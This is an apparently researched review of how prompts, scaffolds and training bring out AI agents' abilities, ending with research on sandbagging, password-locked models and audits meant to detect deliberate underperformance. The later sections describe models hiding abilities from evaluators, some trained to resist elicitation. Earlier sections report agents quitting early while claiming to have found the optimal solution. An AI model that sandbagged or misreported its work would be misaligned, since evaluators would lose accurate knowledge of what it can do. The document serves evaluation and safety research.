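No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with mini-SWE-agent, 38 with OpenCode, and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code. On a larger set of mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. Cost varied much more. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

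Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's solve rate on the hardest tasks was 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. An engineer who had tested only one of these models would have been wrong about how OpenCode affects the other.

The minimal scaffold did even better in another comparison. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested models on 58 chains of coding tasks, and no model had a higher success rate in any of the three alternative scaffolds than in the minimal one, mini-SWE-agent. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke protected tests in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent and in 36–62% in the other scaffolds. Each model had only one attempt per chain in each scaffold, so small benefits from the alternatives could have gone unnoticed.

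### How much of the variation belongs to the model?

*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used public leaderboards to divide the variation in agents' ability between the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. The full SWE-bench Verified leaderboard is poorly suited to this because 93 of its 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and if no other model has used that scaffold, a high score could be due to either. Bulut repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%, though the scaffold's share could plausibly be from 2% to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with much more overlap, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

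These percentages understate how much scaffolds matter. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, a period in which models improved enormously, and the more the models differ in ability, the smaller the scaffold's share becomes, even if its absolute effect stays the same. Bulut's estimates for Terminal-Bench imply that a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of success on a task from 50% to a little over 60%, a useful gain for someone who has already chosen a model.

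### Why five scaffolds solve more than one

*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a quite different result. It compares five leading open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the same 300 software issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that scaffolds steer the same model towards different problems, and that even the best leaves 37 solvable issues unsolved.

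But a union of five attempts also includes luck. Suppose five identical scaffolds each have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 issues. Each would solve about 50, and together they would solve about 97, but only about 3 would be solved by all five. The scaffolds would seem to have very different strengths despite being identical. A fair test would run the best scaffold five times and compare the number of issues it solves at least once with 184. Hao and colleagues describe no such control.

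The reruns by Liu and Han suggest that luck explains much of the difference between scaffolds. On their 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same scaffold again. The tasks that only a given scaffold solved were also different in the second run. However, their models are much newer than GPT-4o, so luck may have mattered more or less in the older result.

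*Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a new multi-agent scaffold solved 145 issues that the older SWE-agent missed, and missed only 10 that SWE-agent solved. With GPT-5.4, the new scaffold solved 82 issues that Claude Code missed, and missed 36 that Claude Code solved. The researchers were testing their own design, and Claude Code is a slightly odd comparison for GPT-5.4 because Anthropic optimised it for its own models. Even so, luck should favour both scaffolds about equally, so a difference of 145 to 10 is strong evidence that scaffolds can still matter in coding.

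### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

METR usually measures models in two general scaffolds of its own. One is a plain reason-and-act loop. The other, Triframe, prompts the model for strategic advice before every action, generates several possible actions and carries out the one that other calls to the model rate highest. Critics suspected that these scaffolds would understate what models can do in commercial agents, which companies have put far more work into.

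METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared scaffolds by a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. When the results were repeatedly resampled, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the plain loop in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary measurements also suggested that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, the more elaborate scaffold, than in the plain loop, while Opus 4.5 did worse.

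METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its budget barely changed the result. METR guesses that the commercial agents did no better because their designers expected a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, even though there was no user. These models are about a year old, and the result may not hold for newer versions of either product.

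Scaffolds with similar scores can still lead to different failures. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan to the end, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks and found that how the agents typically failed depended more on the scaffold than on the model. In OpenCode, for example, both models tended to idle until time ran out. Someone who read only the OpenCode transcripts could easily mistake an effect of the scaffold for a weakness of the model.

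### Rankings, safety tests and simple games

Scaffolds may change models' scores without changing their ranking. *Efficient benchmarking of AI agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), cited by Starace, covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the scaffolds changed, predictions of absolute scores became less accurate, but the ranking stayed stable. A stable ranking is useful for choosing a model, but much less useful for determining whether a model can do a dangerous task at all.

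Starace also cites Gringras (2026), *Safety under scaffolding*, which tested six leading models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations in all. The scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, looked at a narrower behaviour, helping users check answers. A prompt designed to encourage this raised one model to the maximum score and left another unchanged. A scaffold can therefore have a small effect on average but a large one on a particular behaviour in a particular model.

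An older study, *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025), suggests that extra structure helps weaker models more. It tested four open models on small games, with extra calls in which the model reflected on past moves, revised a list of rules between games, or looked ahead a few moves. In rock-paper-scissors, reflection and revised rules raised Llama 3 8B's median score from 17 to 26, while the far larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 22 without them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Llama 3.3 70B usually moved two disks to the goal without the extra calls, but only one when it also had to reflect and plan.

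The results were very unstable. The small model's three scores with reflection and revised rules were 12, 26 and 36. Wong and colleagues attribute such swings to the prompting methods, but much of the instability could be noise if each score comes from a single game. All the scores for this method are whole numbers, which averages over 20 games would rarely be.

### What makes the effect large?

The best-tested explanation is that the scaffold deletes information the model can't find again. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) used 200 short generated scenarios in which a model saw a fact early and later had to choose it from ten options. The model could look the fact up again in one version but not in the other. The table shows how often gpt-6-luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, chose correctly.

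| | Could look the fact up | Could not look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100% | 100% |
| Oldest turns deleted | 100% | 7.5% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern. The failures are unsurprising, because no model could do better than chance once the fact was permanently lost. The more informative result is that both models reliably noticed when something was missing and looked it up if they could. Telling gpt-6-luna to repeat anything important in each reply raised its score from 7.5% to 28.5%, but this often failed to preserve the fact.

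This would explain why coding scores are usually so stable. An agent that forgets what a file contains can open it again, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 can't look up a rule it inferred 40 moves ago. This explanation remains a guess, because Lencevicius tested the idea in artificial scenarios and did not compare coding with games. He also tried to estimate how much each cause contributed to the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but he counted only one run per condition and game, and two runs of the same set-up on one game scored 58 and 18.

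Scaffolds can matter in coding too when the context window is very small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens, a small fraction of what current models accept. A scaffold that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same changes helped three other models without adjustment. Lewis made both changes at once, so shortening old tool results may not explain the whole gain.

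Some of the largest gaps come from faulty connections between the model, the scaffold and the test. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B probably arose because the model often reached its output limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue. Hao and colleagues found that some agents saved their changes in a way that left the submitted patch empty, and adding a single check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. These failures are spurious, and an engineer who finds one can usually fix it in an afternoon.

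Models can also do worse in a scaffold that differs from the one they were trained on. Liu and Han cite Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on recordings from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while the same models before fine-tuning varied far less. There is little sign of such a large drop in leading commercial models. On the tasks that all three scaffolds completed in Liu and Han's larger set, Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, its developer's own scaffold, and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

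Task length and model family are weaker explanations. Longer tasks fill the context, so they should make memory more important, but none of these studies varied length alone. In the GAIA study, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly helped only the Claude models. However, its search tool used each developer's own search service where one existed, so the gain may have come from better search rather than from a trait of the Claude family.

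### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

In coding, the scaffold matters much less than it used to. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues that put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62% with heavy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's own scaffold. For Opus 5.5, the difference is 2 points. The scaffolds differ between these comparisons and the tasks are not exactly the same, so they show a rough trend at best.

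A ceiling effect explains part of the trend, since a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points. But Opus 5.5 still failed about eight of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in each scaffold, and the more elaborate scaffolds did not help, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation. Strong models now seem to do much of the planning and checking that scaffolds used to supply.

It can't do the same for information that the scaffold has removed, which is why even GPT-6 Astra scored much lower with the Standard scaffold on ARC-AGI-3.

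## Which prompts and loops make a model use more of its ability?

A model that plans and checks its own work may still stop long before it has done its best. Fulcrum Research's *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (June 2026) introduced a task that makes early stopping easy to see, because an agent can keep improving its answer until its budget runs out. In follow-up experiments that month, the company roughly doubled the scores by changing only the prompt and the loop.

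### Guessing a hidden judge's taste

The agent has to write instructions for writing poems that a hidden judge will score highly. The judge is a language model with a rubric inspired by a poet's style, such as Milton's, and the agent never sees the rubric.

For each test, the agent writes instructions and chooses how many poems to generate. Another model writes the poems and the judge scores them, which uses one label per poem from the agent's budget. To test whether archaic words raise scores, for example, the agent could use 20 labels on poems with them and 20 on poems without, then compare the averages. When it is ready, the agent submits its best instructions, and its final score depends on how well they work for new topics. Fulcrum scales the scores by the difference in score between poems written with no guidance and poems written with the rubric in view.

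Fulcrum Research found that leading models did better with more labels but left many unused. Agents given larger label budgets generally used more labels, but a smaller share of the budget. Claude Fable 5 was the best model at small budgets, but it stopped improving at the largest, where it matched the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Fulcrum splits performance into efficiency (how much the score rises per label) and propensity (how many labels the agent uses before it stops). An agent that gains 0.1 per 1,000 labels and stops after 3,000 gains 0.3 in total. It could do better by learning more from each label or by using more labels before it stops. Multiplying the two is only a rough guide, because real progress slows as the agent continues. Propensity is close to goal-directedness but not identical, since an agent with nothing left to learn is right to stop.

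### What the agent hears about the task

The follow-up used five different judges, and the agent was usually Opus 4.6. The researchers first tried two additions to the prompt. One was a short note that the task "is learnable from train feedback", that instructions scoring around 9 existed, and that a score of 4 was far from the best. The other was general search advice, such as trying very different ideas, running controlled comparisons and studying the best and worst poems.

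The learnability note alone raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 labels. Most of the later tests with Opus 4.6 combined the note with the search advice. Together they made the agent more efficient without making it use more labels. With a budget of 10,000, the agent used fewer labels than before but produced about 1.3 times as many tokens, so it was apparently thinking more about each result.

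A long prompt that urged the agent to really try, and explained what that would mean, did not help. Encouragement closed only part of the gap in the block-building study by Everitt and colleagues. Telling an agent what is achievable seems to work better than telling it to try hard.

### Four ways to keep an agent working

The researchers also tried four changes to the scaffold:

- In the "work harder" loop, the scaffold saved each final submission and told the agent to keep looking for improvements.
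- With the submission gate, the agent was free to submit but learned that its final evaluation would unlock only after it had spent 95% of its labels.
- With handoff, the scaffold shut down the agent when it submitted and started a fresh one on the same files, with the saved instructions and a summary from its predecessor.
- With frequent compaction, the scaffold summarised the context every 40,000 tokens and kept only about the last 5,000 in full.

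The first two worked badly. In 13 of 15 "work harder" runs with 10,000 labels, the agent declared that it had finished or could find nothing better. It kept replying to the scaffold but stopped using labels, with more than half left on average. One agent had used 3,400 labels when it wrote that its instructions, which scored 5.6 to 5.9, represented "the optimal solution". Agents behind the gate used nearly all their labels, but they wasted many by retesting old instructions in very large batches.

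Handoff and compaction gave the highest scores. Handoff combined with the two prompt additions roughly doubled the ordinary score at every budget and raised scores from all five judges. Handoff without the additions also helped, but less.

With smaller budgets, agents already used nearly all their labels, so the researchers tested handoff in stages. They told an agent that it had 200 labels, replaced it when it submitted, and repeated this until the real budget of 1,000 was gone. Scores still rose, but the agents used about 2.4 times as many tokens as with the prompt alone and made about the same progress per token. They got more from each label because they were willing to use more tokens for thinking. Whether the gain counts as efficiency or propensity therefore depends on whether the researcher measures labels or tokens.

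Telling an agent that it has only 200 labels might also make it use them more carefully, regardless of what else is in its context. Compaction improved scores without changing the stated budget, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a fresh start helps

Fulcrum suspects that agents put in less effort as their context fills up. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Fork-and-Flush* that agents instead get stuck on their early ideas. They ran the same agent eight times on one research task, and its final scores ranged from 68.3 to 100. Each run mostly refined one kind of solution, even when much more computation was available.

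Their remedy has two parts. "Flushing" clears the conversation but keeps the files, much like handoff. "Forking" starts four copies of the agent, lets each work for a while and continues with the best one. On 11 long tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1, an ordinary run averaged 0.45, flushing alone 0.55, forking alone 0.57, and both together 0.71. All four methods had the same compute budget, so extra tokens can't explain these gains, though they might explain some of Fulcrum's.

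A fresh context does not reliably lead an agent to a new idea. In one fork during a shape-packing task, three of the four new agents kept the old approach. The fourth switched to a different one in its first submission, and the run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs.

Cai and colleagues also report that agents stuck to their early ideas despite periodic compaction, which seems to conflict with Fulcrum's result. But they did not compare runs with and without compaction, so compaction may have helped without solving the problem. Fulcrum's compaction may also have been more aggressive. A summary can easily preserve the conclusion that nothing else is worth trying, and shortening the context more often won't necessarily remove that conclusion.

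### Early stopping on other tasks

Agents also stop early on tasks more realistic than writing poems for a judge to score. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. It usually claimed to have finished and rarely mentioned the time.

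Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it was good. Only 26% of the submissions made just before stopping were the run's best so far. Other runs of the same model that had a similar score at that point and kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average.

GPT-5.5's results show why it is useful to separate efficiency from propensity. The model ended 97% of its runs itself, typically after a fifth of the allowed time. It came last of the seven models in improvement relative to the time allowed but second in improvement per hour worked. The second measure favours models that stop early, because early progress is usually the fastest, but GPT-5.5 still came third when Zheng and colleagues compared all the models over the same early period.

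They then used the recorded runs to estimate what would happen if the scaffold started a new run whenever an agent quit, and kept the best result. This would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE. Restarting agents that had merely gone a while without progress did not help. These estimates come from separate runs, and nobody told agents that had quit to continue. On AutoLab, the gain came mostly from using more time, since a well-chosen number of shorter runs did about as well for the same amount of work.

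*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 tasks that involve improving the efficiency of software that trains and runs AI models. In three runs, agents that had declared themselves finished were told to continue, and they improved their scores by 7%, 14% and 25%. This approach was very similar to Fulcrum's failed "work harder" loop. It may have worked better because a speed measurement is less ambiguous than a judge's opinion of a poem and has no obvious maximum. But the researchers selected these three runs as examples, so the usual gain could be much smaller.

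Search agents also leave budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro could make up to 100 searches per question but made about 14. It answered 12.6% of a set of hard browsing questions correctly. Reminding it of its unused budget each time it proposed an answer helped only up to a point. A running count of the remaining budget, with brief advice on how to use it, raised accuracy to 14.6%. With the count and a limit of ten calls per tool, accuracy was 12.8%, about the same as the ordinary agent with ten times the budget. Unlike Fulcrum's gate, the count gave the agent no reason to waste its remaining budget.

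A larger budget is often not enough, however. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn a model's ability at a task into something cheaper to run. In 48 of 60 runs, the result was clearly worse than the model. The budget cut off 21 of the 60 runs, and removing the limit helped some agents a lot, but most of the shortfall had other causes. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often marked the task complete early on.

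Fulcrum concludes that current models can do far more than they show, particularly on tasks that are hard to check. Its experiments don't test the claim about hard-to-check tasks, because its own task is scored automatically. One of its founders, who posts as zef, works on agent infrastructure, so the company also has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter. The forum discussion *we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad* includes the opposite guess, that the elicitation gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning on many tasks, which should bring out most of the ability that is easy to reach. Messy tasks with no clear measure of success might be an exception, and the two views are similar on those.

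### Did the learnability note correct a belief or give something away?

The note may have worked by correcting the agent's false belief that it had reached the limit of the task. An agent stuck at 4 may only have run out of ideas, but in the "work harder" runs, agents readily concluded that the task allowed nothing better. If this explanation is right, the agent already had the ability to do better, and its low score was partly a spurious failure.

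But the note also contained facts. Fulcrum had designed the judges, so it could tell the agent that a score of 9 was possible, whereas someone working on an open research problem usually has no such assurance. Such information helps even a simple program with no false beliefs to correct. Zheng and colleagues wrote a program that decides when to end a run by comparing its score with other models' scores on the same task. For the same average working time, it beat the best simple rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab. A version that instead used the time since the last improvement gained only 2.6 points.

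Both explanations can be true, and which one matters more depends on the purpose of the test. The note is fair elicitation if the test is whether a model can work out a rubric from scores, because it reveals nothing about the rubric. But a model doing research unaided has to decide for itself whether to keep looking, and the note takes that decision away from the model. Testing the note without its numbers would show how much of its effect depended on them.

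Models can also be too confident that a task is possible. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gave models elementary school-level problems with no solution, and none scored above 15%, because they kept inventing answers. Telling every agent that its task is solvable would presumably make this worse.

### Worked examples and more reasoning

A worked example shows a model what kind of answer is acceptable. On the unsolvable problems, one example raised o1's score from 13.75% to 30%, and adding another short prompt raised it to 41.25%. These scores come from single answers, not agent runs, but they are hard to interpret in the same way as the learnability note, because an example of an unsolvable problem reveals that the test contains such problems.

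Examples take little compute to run, but someone has to write them and they take up space in the context. They can also supply too much of the solution, as critics of the early reason-and-act experiments argued. More detailed instructions don't always help. In the Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible How Task Complexity Limits AI Research Assistants* (2025), how complex a data task was explained agents' failures, while how specific the instructions were had no significant effect.

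Raising the reasoning effort is even easier, though it uses more tokens. On ARC-AGI-3, it helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal when the scaffold discarded the model's earlier reasoning. It helps much less when a model has misunderstood what it is allowed to do. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would leave code alone when asked to fix a bug that did not exist. The model left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt made a bigger difference, and the paper concludes that agents need to know that doing nothing is a valid outcome.

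Long reasoning can also hurt when all steps share one budget. *PORA* (2026) points out that thinking longer at one step may help when the budget is ample but do harm when it is tight, because less is left for later steps. Its proposed method trains an agent to choose between short and long reasoning by comparing the results of each from the same point in a task.

### Repeated sampling

Researchers can also leave the agent as it is, run it many times and keep the best result. Suppose five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N runs is:

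```
expected best = average + a(N) x standard deviation
```

Here a(N) is about 1.5 for ten runs and 2.5 for a hundred. Ten times as many runs therefore adds only one standard deviation, and models whose results vary little between runs gain very little.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared different numbers of independent agents on 12 long tasks. Twenty agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain that about a hundred achieved. Running many agents is of little use without a reliable way to pick the best result, such as a speed test or a proof checker.

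A model can sometimes do more than the best of a hundred runs shows. When Wang and colleagues divided a hundred agents into ten teams whose members could read each other's notes, the best team beat the best single agent on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a task that involved writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof, the score rose from 19.0 to 54.8. The team setup goes well beyond minimal scaffolding, but it used the same small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for the same amount of time as the single agents.

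Teams with a manager did worse than independent agents on all three tasks with reported results. Workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Fulcrum had also tried a manager that divided the label budget between other agents, without success, but did not pursue the idea very far.

Several short runs can replace one long run if the task doesn't require much building on earlier work. When Hu and colleagues gave both approaches the same total computing time, the best of four short runs achieved 102.6% of the long run's score for optimising a single operation, but only 77.3% for optimising a whole system. The better approach also depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them.

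## Do elicitation methods find abilities known to be hidden?

A prompt or loop that raises a score has brought out some ability, but the new score doesn't show how much remains hidden. If an agent improves from 40% to 60%, its limit might be 60% or 95%. Ordinary tests therefore can't show whether an elicitation method is good or only better than a poor starting point. To address this, some researchers build models with a known ability that stays hidden by default, then measure how much of it each method recovers.

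### Models with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password (by default, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") gave no help with the task, so any difference between a model's scores with and without it comes from ability that the model has but doesn't normally show.

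Evaluators then try to recover the ability without the password, and later studies express the result as a share:

```
                   score after elicitation - locked score
share recovered =  --------------------------------------
                     score with password - locked score
```

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points, or 80%.

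The main experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, now obsolete, and four kinds of tasks: coding, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and multiple-choice questions. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations.

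The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them far below the scores they reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic had used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. When the task was to explain faults in code, even the reference answers left the locked model well below its score with the password. Answers from the strong model it had learned to imitate closed nearly all of that gap, so the reference answers were probably hard for it to copy.

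Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts and reinforces the better ones, so it needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

### Why one demonstration can be enough

One worked solution can show a model which of its existing behaviours is wanted, but it can't teach the model algebra. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could have the answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". If a model can already give all three answers, it needs only one example to show which is wanted.

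This may also explain why multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations. Suppose a model could be following any of 1,024 equally likely patterns of behaviour. Learning which of four letters is correct can rule out three quarters of the patterns on average, so about five questions would leave only one. A single long written solution might fit only one pattern. Real training is much less efficient, but a long solution still contains far more information than a letter.

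Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model absorbs from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is how many bits of surprise the right answer causes. They subtract the trained model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

```
information absorbed = sum over training examples of
    (loss before training on the example - final loss on new examples)
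```

Suppose two models start with a loss of 5 bits and finish at 1 bit. The first gets there after one example and absorbs 4 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 3 bits, and absorbs 2,000 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first must already have had nearly everything it needed. Training on random answers gives a total of about zero, because nothing the model learns from them helps with new questions. Learning the answer format can also produce a quick early gain, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer itself.

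*Bits That Count* uses this measure and reports that when training elicits an ability rather than teaching it, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap. So few parameters have very little room to store a new skill.

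### Which methods recover the most?

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that comparison steering failed, while prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities, except in writing code, where only fine-tuning worked. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) adds that the prompts included worked examples and that fine-tuning was generally the most effective method.

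Le and colleagues repeated the comparison on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90–103% of the hidden performance, and adding random noise recovered at most 3%. They also tried a different kind of steering, in which they measured the activations along one direction while the model was answering properly, then set the locked model's activations along that direction to the same value. This recovered 94–101%. On three of the original models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%, so the earlier failure seems to have come more from the kind of steering used than from steering in general.

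Both methods failed on a harder type of model from *The Elicitation Game*. This type had a second round of training, called circuit breaking, which changes the model's internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, and the new steering made the model slightly worse. With the password, the model was still almost as accurate as before. An evaluator without the password could easily have concluded, after the best available methods failed, that the model lacked the ability.

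The new steering is also hard to use in practice because it needs a few examples of the model answering properly. In most of these tests, the researchers used the password to get them. When they didn't use it at all, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance on hazardous-knowledge questions. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. It instead writes the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers part of the ability and gives the method examples to work from.

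### Reinforcement learning can miss what demonstrations find

Jang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-14B to withstand reinforcement learning. On a coding benchmark, the model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when hiding its ability. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the difference in a weakly locked version but very little in a strongly locked one. Supervised fine-tuning on good solutions from a much smaller model brought the strongly locked version back to its normal level in about 100 steps. On biology questions, ten steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%.

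This result is less encouraging for reinforcement learning than the one from 2024. Greenblatt and colleagues' models imitated a weak model that was sometimes right, so the training had some correct answers to reinforce. But Jang and colleagues used only one reinforcement-learning algorithm and one family of models, and a stronger procedure might have recovered more. When they merely told an unlocked model to do badly, reinforcement learning restored its performance on a programming task within 100 steps.

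### An audit by people who did not know the answer

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a blue team could identify such models without being told. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B that simulated sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. The other three were benign, though two of them had odd habits such as switching languages. The blue team had tests of reasoning, coding, science, hacking and noughts and crosses to work with.

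In the first round, the blue team had 160 working hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment and was suspicious of all three benign models, one of which was a copy of the small reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, but the benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did.

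In the second round, the team could also fine-tune the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. One demonstration per task was enough to expose Cedar. The team had classified Oak correctly in the first round, but in the second it ran out of time to build the training for Oak's hacking task and judged Oak benign. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points.

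Fine-tuning on a different task helped Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not Oak, which underperformed on only one task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped neither, though it had worked in some earlier studies. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who only wants a reliable score can fine-tune every model without knowing which ones were sandbagging.

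### Did training reveal the ability or create it?

Oak's 35-point gain from fine-tuning is suspiciously large, because its password raised the score by only 13 points. Cedar also did better after fine-tuning than with its password. Either the demonstrations taught the models something, or they brought out ability that the passwords had not. The team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which would inflate the gain somewhat.

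In noughts and crosses, teaching can look like elicitation. After a single demonstration, most models, including benign ones, scored nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen.

If a benign model gains from the same training, the training may be teaching the ability rather than revealing it, but this isn't conclusive, since benign models can have unused ability too. In the audit, one demonstration raised the small reference model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points. As a different check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, which should teach them nothing. This raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, but by far too little to explain the main results.

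Gains on material that the demonstrations did not cover are better evidence that the model already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that examples from one domain usually unlocked the others, even between coding and mathematics, and even when each domain had its own password. A few coding solutions can hardly have taught the model mathematics. But the absence of such transfer proves little, as Oak shows. Le and colleagues' steering results are also hard to explain as teaching, because they changed the activations in the same way for every question, so the change contained no answers.

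Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, go further and use reinforcement learning with random rewards, which don't depend on whether answers are right. Even when they replaced the training questions with random tokens, a partly trained model called OLMo-2 improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on arithmetic problems, provided that the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem. Without the instruction, it never got above 23%.

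The 68.5% is the best result of 32 runs, and many runs gained much less. Picking the best run requires a scored test, which reintroduces some information about correct answers, but choosing one of 32 runs supplies at most five bits, which is very little to learn arithmetic from. A model may fail to improve under random rewards by chance, so the method is much better at showing that an ability is present than that it is absent.

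The same study shows that an ordinary score can reveal little about how a model will respond to training. Two versions of OLMo both scored 3.5%, but when training rewarded correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively. It is unclear whether the second version should count as having had the ability before that training. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity for single facts. Models learned a medical code fastest when they already had some knowledge of it that they couldn't reliably produce, so training on such a fact partly draws out existing knowledge and partly adds to it.

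### How natural is artificial hiding?

A locked model is probably easier to unlock than a model that fails for ordinary reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the strong behaviour on the same task where they then hid it, so it may have been unusually easy to elicit. They consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. In a toy experiment, small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though still not many.

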